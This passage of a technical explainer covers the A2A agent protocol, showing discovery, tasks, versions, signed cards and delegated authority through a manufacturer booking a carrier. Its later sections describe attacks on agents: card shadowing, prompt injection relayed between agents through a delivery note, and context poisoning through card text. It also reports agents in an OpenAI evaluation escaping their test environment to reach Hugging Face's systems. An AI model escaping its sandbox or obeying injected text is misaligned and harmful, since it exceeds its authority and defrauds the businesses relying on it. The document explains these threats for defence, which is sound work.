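The fixed address helps only if the manufacturer already knows whose domain to check. If its usual carrier has no trucks on Thursday, the planner needs to find others, and A2A has no standard registry to search. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) describes three alternatives. A company can use a public catalogue, keep an internal registry or enter the locations of cards by hand. All three lead to the same kind of card. For the manufacturer, a short internal list of approved carriers is probably enough, since it needs an account with a carrier before it can book anything.

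Several other projects also help agents find each other:

- Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD) appeared in the summer of 2026. According to Branscombe, its authors come from Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face, with contributions from eight other companies, including Cisco, Nvidia and Salesforce. Branscombe points out that whoever controls how services can be found also influences which ones are easy to find.
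- AGNTCY is a Linux Foundation project that began at Cisco. It covers discovery and identity, and builds on a separate framework for describing agents.
- Agent Network Protocol (ANP) gives each agent a decentralised identifier, which other agents can use to look up its public keys. ANP also carries messages between agents, so it is an alternative to A2A as well as a way to find agents.

### Matching a task to a skill

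Suppose a registry returns 50 cards. One carrier offers to "book a delivery", another offers "freight scheduling", and a third offers "last-mile logistics" but only delivers small parcels. Ordinary code can't identify which carriers could move 400 bearings, because A2A has no shared vocabulary for skills. Ghumare concludes that a developer must either write a routing table or let a model choose.

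A routing table is a fixed list of which agent gets which kind of task. The manufacturer could send every truck booking to one carrier and, if that carrier has no space, try a second. This is predictable and takes little computation, but somebody has to update the table when a carrier changes its services.

*What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (Schifter, 2026) describes the other approach at Eon, a cloud data company. Eon's assistant fetches an agent's card and turns it into a tool for the orchestrator's model, using the listed skills and their examples as the tool's description. When a customer's administrator pastes in the address and credentials of a new agent, the assistant can use it for the next question without any new code. Eon also added a switch that prevents the orchestrator from choosing an agent by itself but still lets users ask for that agent by name.

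With this approach, how a carrier describes itself probably affects how often the planner's model chooses it, as happens with tool descriptions. The manufacturer could limit this effect by keeping a list of approved carriers and letting the model choose only from that list.

### Choosing among several offers

Even if every card is accurate, the planner may choose badly among the offers it receives. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a market where some LLM agents buy for synthetic customers and others sell for synthetic businesses. In one example, a customer wants a restaurant that serves agua fresca and empanadas and has free parking. The customer's agent searches for businesses, asks several of their agents about the menu and parking, and then makes a deal with one.

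The researchers measured economic welfare, roughly the value the deals produced. Microsoft reports that welfare fell for almost every model as the number of search results increased from 3 to 100. The researchers had expected it to rise, because a longer list should contain better matches. The agents contacted only a few of the businesses on the longer lists. Welfare also fell when the search results were worse. There was a large gap between the leading models and open-source ones.

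The order of the offers mattered even more. About 80% to 100% of the agents accepted the first proposal without looking at any others. A business could therefore gain more by replying quickly than by making a better offer. If the planner behaved this way, it might choose a carrier that replied in two seconds over a cheaper one that took a minute to check its trucks.

These agents used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may compare more offers. But the manufacturer can easily avoid the problem by using ordinary code to collect the carriers' offers, as it could with the suppliers' stock figures. The code could wait ten minutes, remove offers that would arrive after Thursday and sort the rest by price. The model would then need to read only the conditions that code can't compare, such as a requirement for a forklift at the plant.

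### Giving the carrier a task

A2A uses three kinds of object to represent work. A message is one communication between the client and the agent, made of parts that can hold text, files, links or structured data. A task is a unit of work with an ID, a state and a history. An artifact is something a task produces, such as a booking confirmation.

The planner starts by sending a message. This request uses the first interface on the carrier's card and leaves out the login details:

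```http
POST /a2a/rest/message:send HTTP/1.1
Content-Type: application/a2a+json
A2A-Version: 1.0

{
  "message": {
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "messageId": "msg-301",
    "parts": [{"text": "Book a truck for 400 motor bearings from the supplier's warehouse to our plant, arriving by 18:00 on Thursday."}]
  },
  "configuration": {"returnImmediately": true}
}
```

The carrier's agent can answer a simple question with a single message and create no task. A client therefore has to accept a message as a complete answer. A booking takes longer, so the exchange might go like this:

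1. The carrier's server creates a task and returns its ID, `task-58`. The task's state is `SUBMITTED`.
2. The agent starts looking for a truck, and the state changes to `WORKING`.
3. The agent finds a truck that needs a loading dock, but it doesn't know whether the plant has one. It changes the state to `INPUT_REQUIRED` and includes the question.
4. The planner answers in a new message that contains the ID `task-58`. As Workato's *A2A Protocol* explains, this ID lets the agent resume the paused task.
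5. The agent books the truck, adds the confirmation as an artifact and changes the state to `COMPLETED`.

Dougherty (2026) says in *Talking to Agents with a2a (as a human!)* that keeping artifacts separate from the conversation helps people and agents avoid reopening earlier choices. The planner should take the booking number from the artifact, because earlier messages may mention trucks that the agent considered and rejected.

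Version 1.0 has nine task states. In messages, each name starts with `TASK_STATE_`.

| State | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `SUBMITTED` | Active | The carrier has received the request |
| `WORKING` | Active | The agent is looking for a truck |
| `INPUT_REQUIRED` | Paused | The agent needs to know about the loading dock |
| `AUTH_REQUIRED` | Paused | The agent needs a credential or a person's approval |
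| `COMPLETED` | Final | The agent has finished and returned a confirmation |
| `FAILED` | Final | The carrier's booking system is down |
| `CANCELED` | Final | The planner has called off the request |
| `REJECTED` | Final | The carrier does not serve that region |
| `UNSPECIFIED` | None | The data format needs a value for zero |

The states describe only the task's progress. An agent could complete its task by reporting that no truck is free, so the planner has to read the result before telling anyone that the delivery is on its way.

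Suppose an employee then finds 400 bearings at another plant. If the task is still open, the planner can send a `CancelTask` request. If the task has already reached a final state, the server returns a `TaskNotCancelableError`. The task also accepts no more messages at that point, so the planner has to start a new task to cancel the booking. If the new task uses the same context ID, which groups related tasks, the agent can refer to the earlier conversation. Even when the server accepts a cancellation, the planner should confirm that the carrier has released any truck it reserved.

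### The blocking default

The request above sets `returnImmediately` to true. Without this setting, the server doesn't respond until the task reaches a final or paused state. Google Cloud documents the same behavior for its own A2A service. Waiting is convenient when an answer takes five seconds, but a booking might take 20 minutes, and many servers and gateways close a connection long before that.

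Eon had this problem with an agent that investigates technical faults. The agent worked on engineers' own computers, but in production it was behind a gateway that closed connections after 60 seconds. Every long request and every retry failed at that limit, until the assistant ran out of time and the user got nothing. Eon fixed this by switching to streaming, which keeps the connection active with regular updates.

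As with orders over MCP, a retry could book a second truck, because the carrier's agent may keep working after the connection closes. Before retrying, the planner should check whether the original task exists. Version 1.0 makes this possible with `ListTasks`, which returns the tasks the caller is allowed to see. In earlier versions, a client that had lost a task's ID had no standard way to find the task. The carrier could also use the message ID to recognise a repeated request.

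### Following the task's progress

Once the task is running, the planner can follow it in three ways.

| Method | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Polling | The planner repeatedly asks for the task's state | Most requests return nothing new |
| Streaming | The server sends each update over an open connection | The connection may break |
| Webhook | The server sends each update to an address that the planner has registered | The planner needs an address that the carrier can reach |

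Polling works even if the manufacturer's firewall blocks all incoming connections. If the booking takes 20 minutes and the planner checks every 10 seconds, it makes 120 requests to detect perhaps four changes. Checking once a minute would reduce this to 20 requests, but the planner might then receive the question about the loading dock almost a minute late.

With streaming, the planner receives that question at once. According to Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1*, the stream ends when the task pauses or reaches a final state, so the planner has to open a new stream after answering. If the connection breaks before the stream ends, the planner can subscribe to the task again.

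A webhook suits long tasks because the planner doesn't have to keep a connection open. The carrier's server must include the credentials the planner supplied and should retry failed deliveries. The same update may arrive twice, so the planner's program should check the task ID so that a repeated "completed" doesn't trigger a second payment. The carrier's server should also refuse to call private network addresses. Otherwise, an attacker could register an address inside the carrier's network and use the server to reach it.

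All three methods depend on the carrier's server keeping a record of the task. The standard examples keep tasks and webhook registrations in memory, so a restart would erase them. The carrier should store both in a database.

### What the client can't see

An A2A client sees the other agent's card, messages, task states and artifacts, but not its model, tools, memory or plan. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* calls this opaque execution, meaning agents can work together without sharing their "internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations".

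Opacity protects the carrier's business because the planner can book a truck without seeing other customers' deliveries or how the carrier sets its prices. The carrier can also replace its model or booking tool without asking the manufacturer to change anything. Likewise, the carrier can't see the planner's spending limit. But an agent can still reveal such things in a message, so each company has to control what its agent writes.

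Opacity also makes answers harder to check. Schifter gives the example "Tasks succeeded 41,203 times last week". A reader can't tell which tables the agent used, how recent they were or what counted as success. Eon therefore built an extension, which is an optional addition to A2A. An agent declares the extension in its card, and a client requests it in a header. Each answer now comes with the database query, the sources, their age and any warnings. The carrier could use a similar extension to show whether "a truck is available on Thursday" came from a confirmed reservation or a list of planned routes. The planner would have to support the extension too, and A2A has no registry where the planner's developers could look up what an unfamiliar extension does.

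Errors can also get lost. At Eon, a failed agent often returned an event with an error message but no content. Frameworks tend to drop events without content when they assemble the model's prompt, so the orchestrator didn't receive the error and answered from the information it already had. Eon now turns every error into text that the model can read. After the first version of this fix, the orchestrator mentioned one old error in every later answer, so Eon had to instruct it to try the agent again.

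A client also can't see how full the other agent's context window is. Some of Eon's conversations worked for 20 minutes and then started to fail because the remote agent had been adding every message to the same history. A2A has no standard way for an agent to report that its context is full and request a new conversation. Eon's workaround is to change part of the context ID, which starts a new conversation with the remote agent. If the planner did this during a booking, it would have to repeat the deadline and the part number.

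### Matching versions

The planner's client has to send its A2A version in a header with every request. If the header is missing, the server assumes version 0.3, not the latest one. A mistake here matters because version 1.0 changed many of the details that programs rely on:

| | Version 0.3 | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Where to send tasks | One `url` on the card | An ordered list, `supportedInterfaces` |
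| Method for sending a message | `message/send` | `SendMessage` |
| State of a running task | `working` | `TASK_STATE_WORKING` |
| How to tell text from other parts | A field called `kind` | The name of the field, such as `text` |
| A message sent after a task has begun | The server tolerated it | The server returns an error |

An old program that waits for `completed` might keep polling after the state has become `TASK_STATE_COMPLETED`. The rule in the last row applies to streams, where an agent now has to send either one message or a task followed by updates. Ghumare describes this as the most common problem for developers who upgrade an existing agent, and it appears only when the agent runs.

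If a client that uses version 0.3 contacts an agent that supports only 1.0, the server returns `VersionNotSupportedError`. The agent's owner has to fix this by offering a 0.3 interface, as the carrier's card does, and turning on compatibility mode in its software development kit (SDK), the library that implements the protocol.

The SDKs for different programming languages also reach new versions at different times. The JavaScript SDK reached stable 1.0 on July 22, 2026, four months after the specification. If the carrier had written its agent in JavaScript, it would have had to use a pre-release or stay on 0.3 until July, even if the manufacturer was ready in March. The Java version took six months of work and seven pre-releases, according to Quarkus' *A2A Java SDK 1.0.0.Final Released*. Some services take even longer to upgrade. Eon was still using 0.3 in August 2026, and Vectara's *A2A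 Protocol* describes a service that publishes a 0.3 card. The manufacturer should expect to support both versions for a while.

### Comparing A2A with other protocols

A company could also ask whether A2A is faster or more reliable than its alternatives. Du, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ProtocolBench*, compared A2A with ACP, ANP and Agora, a protocol in which agents agree on a routine for each kind of exchange. They used the same model, prompts and agents each time and changed only the protocol. There were four tests:

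- In GAIA, a small team answered questions about documents.
- In Streaming Queue, a coordinator distributed 1,000 questions among four workers.
- In Fail-Storm Recovery, eight agents in a ring passed questions along until one of them had the relevant text. Every two minutes, the researchers shut down three agents, which then rejoined.
- In Safety Tech, two medical agents exchanged patients' questions while the researchers tried to intercept or replay the messages.

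The table shows the results of the queue and failure tests.

| Protocol | Mean time per question | Time for all 1,000 | Answers found before failures | Answers found after failures | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACP | 9.66 s | 40.3 min | 14.76% | 13.64% | 8.05 s |
| A2A | 9.70 s | 40.5 min | 14.74% | 14.57% | 8.00 s |
| ANP | 11.36 s | 47.4 min | 14.88% | 12.94% | 8.00 s |
| Agora | 13.14 s | 55.0 min | 14.91% | 12.12% | 8.00 s |

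ACP and A2A were about equally fast, and the other two protocols were clearly slower. Converting messages into and out of each format accounts for very little of the gap. Du, Su and colleagues timed this step on its own with four workers, and it took 0.13 milliseconds for ACP and 4 milliseconds for Agora. Questions took 3.5 seconds longer with Agora than with ACP. The researchers attribute the rest of the gap to extra negotiation, encryption and session handling.

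This explanation doesn't fit all of the data. ANP's fastest question took 0.24 seconds and Agora's took 0.52, while no question over ACP or A2A took less than 6.8 seconds. If ANP and Agora had only added work to every question, their fastest times should have been longer too. The software for each protocol may have handled some questions differently, but the paper doesn't investigate this. A check with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced the same ranking, but its times were all under 5 milliseconds, too short to include a call to a model, so it is weak evidence about the gap of several seconds.

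The recovery times are almost identical and include a fixed two-second delay before the agents restart. According to the main text, each protocol kept its own methods for retrying and reconnecting, but according to the appendix, the researchers turned these off and used one recovery layer for all four protocols. If the appendix is right, the test mostly measured that shared layer.

Du, Su and colleagues also built a router that picks a protocol for each job, and report that it cut recovery time by 18%, from 8.00 to 6.55 seconds. But the router picked A2A for this test, and the 8.00-second baseline was also measured with A2A. The improvement must therefore come from something other than the choice of protocol, such as the router's own software or variation between runs.

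A2A seems to have kept more of its communication working after the failures. It found 99% as many answers as before, compared with 92% for ACP, 87% for ANP and 81% for Agora. The prompt told agents to report even loosely related text as an answer, so these figures measure whether messages got through, not whether the answers were correct. Du, Su and colleagues attribute A2A's result to its simple web servers, which had no session to restore after a restart. That is a plausible advantage of the protocol, though ACP's lower score came partly from how its software reused connections.

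The GAIA results are harder to interpret. A2A had an average success score of 9.29, compared with 7.28 for ANP, 6.27 for Agora and 5.25 for ACP. Du, Su and colleagues credit A2A's lightweight messages, but in their own measurements ACP converted messages faster than A2A. The security results depend partly on setup. A2A and ACP lacked protection in two of the five categories, including encrypted transport, but Jones and Blount note that real A2A deployments use encrypted connections. Agora had protection in all five after the researchers strengthened its encryption settings.

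*ProtocolBench* tested only one implementation of each protocol, so it can't show how much of this comes from the protocols themselves. Du, Su and colleagues say they plan to compare several implementations but give no results. *The Cost of a Hop* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) compares two A2A libraries and software for the Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP), another standard for messages between agents. Sinha and Das are not neutral, since they also co-wrote a paper on NLIP, but they included tests of A2A with connection caching, which makes the comparison fairer to A2A.

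The times, in milliseconds, are for a step in which one agent asks another to search Reddit, run on an older and a newer Apple computer.

| Software | Connecting (older computer) | Sending (older computer) | Total (older computer) | Total (newer computer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLIP | 2.6 | 4.6 | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| A2A, official SDK | 62.7 | 5.2 | 69.1 | 31.5 |
| A2A, official SDK with caching | 0.7 | 18.1 | 19.9 | 9.6 |
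| A2A, Python-A2A library | 7.4 | 21.9 | 30.8 | 35.2 |

With its default settings, the official A2A SDK took almost ten times as long as NLIP on the older computer. Nearly all of the difference came from connecting, probably because the SDK fetched the agent card and set up a new client for every request. Caching cut the SDK's total time by 71% on the older computer without changing the protocol. In a larger test of 200 queries on the newer computer, the cached SDK was slightly slower than NLIP at one step and slightly faster at another. Python-A2A was faster than the official SDK on the older computer but slower on the newer one. So most of A2A's apparent disadvantage came from the software and its settings. Sinha and colleagues couldn't explain why sending took longer with caching, and they ran only one request at a time, so a busy server might give different results.

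When a step included a call to an LLM, the protocol made little difference to the average time, which was 778 milliseconds for NLIP, 781 for Python-A2A and 859 for the official SDK. Both studies used A2A software from before version 1.0, so the exact figures may have changed, but the manufacturer wouldn't notice a difference of 60 milliseconds in a booking that takes 20 minutes. A carrier that supported only one of the protocols would affect the manufacturer more.

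## Deciding how far to trust another agent

The planner can now find the carrier's delivery agent and give it a booking, but so far it has assumed that the agent card is genuine. Before the manufacturer spends money through another company's agent, its engineers should ask four questions:

- Is the agent card unaltered?
- Who runs the agent?
- For whom is the agent acting, and what may it do for them?
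- Is the agent competent and honest?

Each question needs different evidence. A criminal can publish an unaltered card, and a reputable carrier can run an agent that makes bad bookings.

### Signed agent cards

Someone who alters the carrier's card could redirect the manufacturer's orders to another server or, as AG2's *Card signing* points out, remove the login requirement. Ghumare describes an attack called shadowing, in which a false card matches a trusted one except for its address.

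The carrier can protect its card with a digital signature. It creates the signature with a private key that nobody else has, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* sets out the procedure:

1. The carrier's software removes the `signatures` field, because a signature can't cover itself, and some fields that hold only default values.
2. It puts the rest into a canonical form, with no extra spaces and the fields in alphabetical order. For example, `{"version": "1.0.0", "name": "Delivery agent"}` becomes `{"name":"Delivery agent","version":"1.0.0"}`. Otherwise, two copies with the same content could need different signatures.
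3. It writes a short header that names the signing algorithm and the key. The header can also give a web address for the public key.
4. It signs the header and the canonical card together and adds the signature to the card.

The planner's software gets the public key, repeats the first two steps on the card it received, and checks the signature against the result. If anyone has changed even one character of the agent's address, the check fails.

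An encrypted web connection already protects the card on its way from the carrier's server. But the signature stays with the card and, as AG2 notes, still works after a client has stored the card or a registry has passed it on.

A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed this exact card. It helps identify the carrier only if the manufacturer knows whose key it is. An impostor can sign a false card with a new key and put that key's address in the header, and the check will succeed. The manufacturer should therefore use a key that the carrier supplied when the two companies signed their contract, or at least accept keys only from the carrier's own domain. The required header fields also don't include an expiry date, so an old card with an abandoned address will pass the check until the carrier withdraws the key.

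A2A doesn't require owners to sign their cards, and it only recommends that clients check signatures. If the planner accepts unsigned cards, an attacker can avoid the check by deleting the signature, so the manufacturer has to set its software to refuse unsigned cards.

### Who runs the agent

The carrier's web certificate is some evidence of who runs the delivery agent, because it shows that the server controls the carrier's domain. The carrier and the supplier also need to know who runs the planner. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital's agent that sends claims to an insurer's agent. If the insurer's agent doesn't check who sent a claim, a criminal can pose as the hospital and submit false ones. Someone could likewise pose as the manufacturer and order 400 bearings on its account.

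*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) recommends ways to apply existing login standards to agents. This Internet-Draft has authors from six companies, including AWS, OpenAI and Okta. It says each agent should have one unique identifier and short-lived credentials linked to a private key, and advises against permanent API keys because anyone who copies one can use it. It also requires that the model never have access to credentials. In the planner's loop, the model can request a call to the supplier, but the surrounding program should add the credentials.

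Getting credentials from another company is harder than getting them from one's own. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes centralised systems, which rely on a registry or identity provider, from decentralised ones. A central provider works well inside the manufacturer, but the carrier has its own provider. Normally, the manufacturer would register the planner with each partner and receive a separate secret from each one. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out that this requires one registration for each agent with each partner, so a company with ten agents and 30 partners would need 300 registrations.

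MCP used to encourage automatic registration, which lets any client register itself. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, warns that this creates anonymous clients that nobody can trace to a company. A newer method, Client ID Metadata Documents, uses a web address as the client's identifier. The manufacturer publishes the planner's details and public key there once, and any partner's login server can read them. According to AGNTCY, the July 2026 version of MCP recommends this method when the companies have not registered beforehand, although the method is still an Internet-Draft.

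AGNTCY also offers an "agent badge", a signed credential that contains the agent's card and names its issuer. A partner can verify where the badge came from without any earlier relationship with the agent's owner, but still has to decide whether to trust the issuer.

### A chain from the buyer to the carrier

Once the supplier knows it is dealing with the manufacturer's planner, it needs to know what the planner is allowed to do. South and colleagues say a third party should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person has given it the necessary permissions.

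Many agents use a person's own login, which South calls impersonation. The main drawback is that the supplier's log would show an order from the buyer even if the planner had placed it on its own. In proper delegation, the agent presents an access token, which is signed data that identifies both the buyer and the agent. The usual standard for this is OAuth, which lets a person give a program limited access to a service without sharing a password.

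So far, the planner has booked the truck itself. Suppose the supplier now offers to arrange delivery, so that the stock agent contacts the carrier. The buyer's authority has to pass through two companies' agents to reach a third:

| From | To | Permissions | Expires after | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Planner | Buy 400 bearings and their delivery, for up to $6,000 in total | 24 hours | The manufacturer's authorisation server |
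| Planner | Stock agent | Fill one order for 400 bearings, up to $5,000, and arrange one delivery, up to $500 | 4 hours | The supplier's stock agent |
| Stock agent | Delivery agent | Book one truck for this order, up to $500 | 30 minutes | The carrier's delivery agent |

A token's audience is the service that should accept it. If someone steals the last token and presents it to the supplier, the supplier should refuse it because the token is only for the carrier.

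*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of a common login standard, requires permissions to be reduced each time one agent delegates to another. There are two main ways to do this. In token exchange, an agent sends its token to an authorisation server and gets back a narrower one. The server can apply the company's current rules, but each exchange takes time. With formats such as Biscuits and Macaroons, whoever holds a token can add restrictions to it without contacting a server.

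The token that the stock agent presents to the carrier might look like this. It follows AGNTCY's example, with an audience and a price limit added:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.manufacturer.example",
  "sub": "buyer@manufacturer.example",
  "aud": "https://agents.carrier.example",
  "exp": 1786460400,
  "cnf": {"jkt": "FINGERPRINT_OF_STOCK_AGENT_KEY"},
  "act": {
    "sub": "supplier-stock-agent",
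    "act": {"sub": "manufacturer-planner"}
  },
  "a2a": {"taskId": "task-12"},
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "agentic_task",
    "actions": ["book_delivery"],
    "datatypes": ["order:ord_5521"],
    "max_price_usd": 500
  }]
}
```

The top-level `sub` field names the buyer. The `act` fields name the agents that have acted for the buyer, with the latest outermost. The `cnf` field links the token to the stock agent's private key, so a thief would need the key as well as the token. The `a2a` field ties the token to the task that the planner gave the stock agent. AGNTCY's example is a proposal, and AGNTCY's identity service doesn't issue such tokens yet. The carrier would also have to trust the manufacturer's authorisation server, or have its own server exchange the token for a local one that still names the buyer and the agents.

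Making each token narrower than the one before doesn't limit total spending. Suppose the planner gives each of two suppliers a $5,000 token. Both tokens are within the buyer's limit of $6,000, but together they allow the planner to spend $10,000 on 800 bearings. Enforcing the limit requires tracking the total, which the manufacturer's authorisation server can do if it issues every token, but not if agents restrict their tokens offline. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system called Bounded Agents, which records an agent's history and budget and rejects forbidden combinations of actions.

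The first permission is also hard to get right. The buyer probably typed "find a replacement for the late bearings", and something has to turn that into a quantity, a price limit and a deadline. South and colleagues propose translating such requests into access rules that people can check. Kasselman and colleagues leave the translation out of their draft. If a model does the translation and sets the limit at $60,000, the chain will allow far too much even if every later token follows the rules.

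### Taking permission back

Suppose the buyer finds bearings at another plant and withdraws the planner's permission. The stock agent may already hold a valid token, and the carrier may not know about the withdrawal. South describes revocation as largely unsolved when agents restrict tokens offline, because nothing automatically notifies the token holders further down the chain. The Shared Signals Framework, an OpenID Foundation standard, lets companies notify each other of such changes almost immediately, but each company has to support it.

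Short token expiry times limit the damage. Here, the stock agent has at most 30 minutes to book a truck after the buyer changes their mind. South also recommends limiting how often an agent can use a token, since an agent can do a lot in 30 minutes. Neither measure cancels a truck that the stock agent has already booked.

Revoking one authorisation must also not remove access that another still supports. Suppose two of the manufacturer's plants have each authorised the stock agent to arrange deliveries, and one plant withdraws its authorisation. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes VERA, a system that would let the agent keep its access as long as the other plant's authorisation is independent and still valid.

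The standards for most of this are unfinished. South concludes that OAuth works well for agents within one company but may fall short when agents from several companies work together or run for a long time without human involvement. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026), an Internet-Draft from Alibaba, tries to combine OAuth extensions for cross-company identity, proof of consent and multi-step delegation.

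The US standards agency NIST is also working on the problem. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to show how companies could apply existing standards to agents. Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* reports that NIST received more than 600 formal responses. NIST has published a summary of the comments and is still collecting feedback, according to *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page of its cybersecurity centre, NCCoE. But the project will at first cover only agents inside a company, not external agents from untrusted sources. It may therefore help the manufacturer control its planner before it helps with an unfamiliar carrier.

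### An agent with more rights than its caller

The stock agent needs to see all reservations to calculate how many bearings are free. Suppose the planner asks who has reserved the other 150 and when they will collect them. The planner has no right to that information, but the stock agent can look it up and may answer in an attempt to be helpful. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, where a program uses its broad rights for someone who lacks them.

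South gives the example of a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a group chat. The agent can read salary data because the officer can, so it may reveal salaries to everyone in the chat.

An agent should act only within the rights that it and its caller share. If an answer goes to a group, everyone in the group needs the right to see it. Suppose a manufacturer's agent asks a supplier's agent how many bearings are available. Telling the supplier's agent "don't reveal other customers' orders" is weak protection, because the model may not follow the instruction. The supplier's database should instead receive the manufacturer's identity with each query and return only the total number of available bearings.

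The database can do this only if the caller's identity reaches it. Schifter reports that this was a problem at Eon, where the meaning of a question can depend on who asks it, since teams and regions can define "active customer" differently. A2A has no dedicated field for the person asking, so without extra work the remote agent would answer as a general service account. Eon put the user and the session in the context ID, which the remote agent reads. One of its agents also uses the person's own access token to read the data catalogue.

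This works for Eon because it controls both the client and the server. A name in a context ID is unverified, so another company's client could enter any name. Under version 1.0, clients also should not create their own context IDs unless they understand how the server will use them. The manufacturer and the supplier should therefore put the buyer's identity in a signed token.

Eon filled a similar gap with an extension for showing an answer's sources. Schifter would choose A2A again, but advises teams to decide early where to put information about the asker and the sources. This is one company's experience, but A2A's lack of a field for the asker affects everyone who uses the protocol.

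Task IDs need the same care as names. Ghumare warns that knowing an ID must not be enough to read a task. The carrier's server should also give the same error for a task that doesn't exist and one the caller isn't allowed to see. Otherwise, a competitor could find out which bookings exist by trying many IDs.

### Asking for permission during a task

The buyer can't foresee every decision. Suppose the only truck that can arrive by Thursday costs $1,200. Together with $5,000 for the bearings, that exceeds the buyer's limit of $6,000. A2A has a task state for this, `AUTH_REQUIRED`:

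1. The delivery agent moves its task to `AUTH_REQUIRED` and explains that the truck costs more than the token allows.
2. The stock agent can't approve the price, so it moves its own task to the same state.
3. The planner can't approve it either, and asks the buyer.
4. The buyer approves this truck at this price.
5. The manufacturer's authorisation server sends a new credential directly to the delivery agent, which continues the booking.

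If the truck had cost $620, the planner could have approved it within its own limit. The specification recommends sending the credential directly because every agent in the chain could read a credential passed back through it. The delivery agent may then continue without telling the stock agent, so the stock agent has to keep following the task.

A2A standardises how an agent pauses for approval, but not what the approval permits. The approval might cover only this truck or any truck up to $1,200, and it might last an hour or a week. AGNTCY reports that a current draft of the specification leaves these decisions to the agent's developers, the issuer of the credential or an extension. The draft does specify that the pause itself authorises nothing and that agents must not assume an approval covers later messages on the same task. The three companies have to agree on the rest.

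The delivery agent also cannot reliably tell what it is being asked to do before its model reads the message. An MCP request names a tool, so ordinary code can block `place_order` or require approval for it. An A2A message has no such name, only content such as "Book a truck for 400 motor bearings". AGNTCY's existing rules therefore apply to tool calls. For messages between agents, AGNTCY proposes an extension in which the client, here the stock agent, declares the skill and actions it wants. The declaration can only reduce the stock agent's permissions, because otherwise it could gain new ones by claiming them.

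### Competence and honesty

No token shows whether the carrier's agent will make a good booking. South and colleagues suggest adding an agent's known limitations to its credentials. In their example, a doctor's agent logs in to a medical portal with the doctor's full access but can't process video, so it ignores a video assessment and makes an incomplete diagnosis. If its credentials had listed that limitation, the portal could have requested a human review. This approach depends on owners describing their agents accurately, which a dishonest owner wouldn't do. For the carrier, a record of past deliveries and a contract with penalties are better evidence.

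Even an honest owner can lose control of an agent. AGNTCY cites an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in which agents looking for ways to complete their task broke out of their test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. AGNTCY argues that limiting permissions to the task would help prevent this. Such limits would reduce what an agent could do with its credentials, but they wouldn't fix the previously unknown software flaw through which these agents escaped.

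### Prompt injection from one agent to the next

An honest agent can also harm its partners if someone else misleads it. Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that the model wrongly follows as an instruction. A model receives its instructions and its data as one sequence of text, so it can confuse the two. With several agents, the effect can spread:

1. An outsider puts text into a document that the carrier's agent reads, such as a delivery note.
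2. The agent's model treats part of the text as an instruction, which changes the agent's reply to the planner.
3. The planner's model reads the reply and may follow it too.
4. The planner sends the supplier a request that it would not otherwise have sent.

Every signature and token in this sequence can be valid. The supplier sees a request from a known customer's agent, within that agent's permissions, and has no sign that a delivery note at another company prompted it. The problem is worse when agents are opaque to each other, because each sees its partner's message but not what the partner read before writing it.

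Ghumare uses "context poisoning" to describe harmful text that arrives in an agent card's descriptions or examples rather than in a message. An orchestrator that turns cards into tool descriptions, as Eon's does, puts this text directly into its model's prompt. A signature doesn't help if the card's owner wrote the text. The manufacturer can reduce the risk by having an employee read each new carrier's card and write the description given to the model.

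### Three defences and what they miss

Booth and colleagues treat preventing prompt injection and limiting the harm after it happens as separate problems. A company needs to do both, because a filter may miss harmful text that the model then follows. The table compares three common defences.

| Defence | What it prevents | What it misses | How it can make the task fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege: the planner gets only the rights it needs | A $50,000 order | An order for 400 bearings from the wrong supplier | The only suitable truck is over the limit |
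| Separating data from instructions | A carrier's reply that makes the planner call a new tool | A false price or date in the reply | A useful but unexpected offer doesn't fit the plan |
| Human approval | An order that the buyer recognises as wrong | A wrong order that looks normal | The buyer is asleep when the offer expires |

Least privilege is the easiest to enforce, because ordinary code can check an order against set limits. But Booth and colleagues ask how to apply it when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. The manufacturer could start with tight limits and let the planner ask for more, as with the $1,200 truck. This is safer than setting generous limits but causes more interruptions.

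The planner's program can separate data from instructions by choosing its steps based on the buyer's request before it reads any outside message. A second model, which has no tools, then reads the carrier's reply and fills in a form with the price, the arrival time and the truck's size. Ordinary code checks the form and passes it on. Harmful text in the reply can still change a value on the form, but it can't make the planner place another order. The method suits a simple booking better than a negotiation. If the supplier offers 250 bearings today and 150 on Thursday, the form may have no place for the second date.

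Human approval works only if the person has time to think. South describes an advertising agent that turns one instruction into hundreds of changes within seconds. A person who had to approve each change would soon approve them without reading. South therefore recommends letting an agent act freely within fixed limits and asking a person only about unusual or risky actions. The agent can send the question to the person's phone and continue with other work.

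AGNTCY recommends that the question put to the buyer include both the original goal and the exact action, since neither is enough to judge by alone. The supplier, part number, quantity and price should come from the order rather than from a summary written by the planner's model, because an injection that changed the order could also change the summary.

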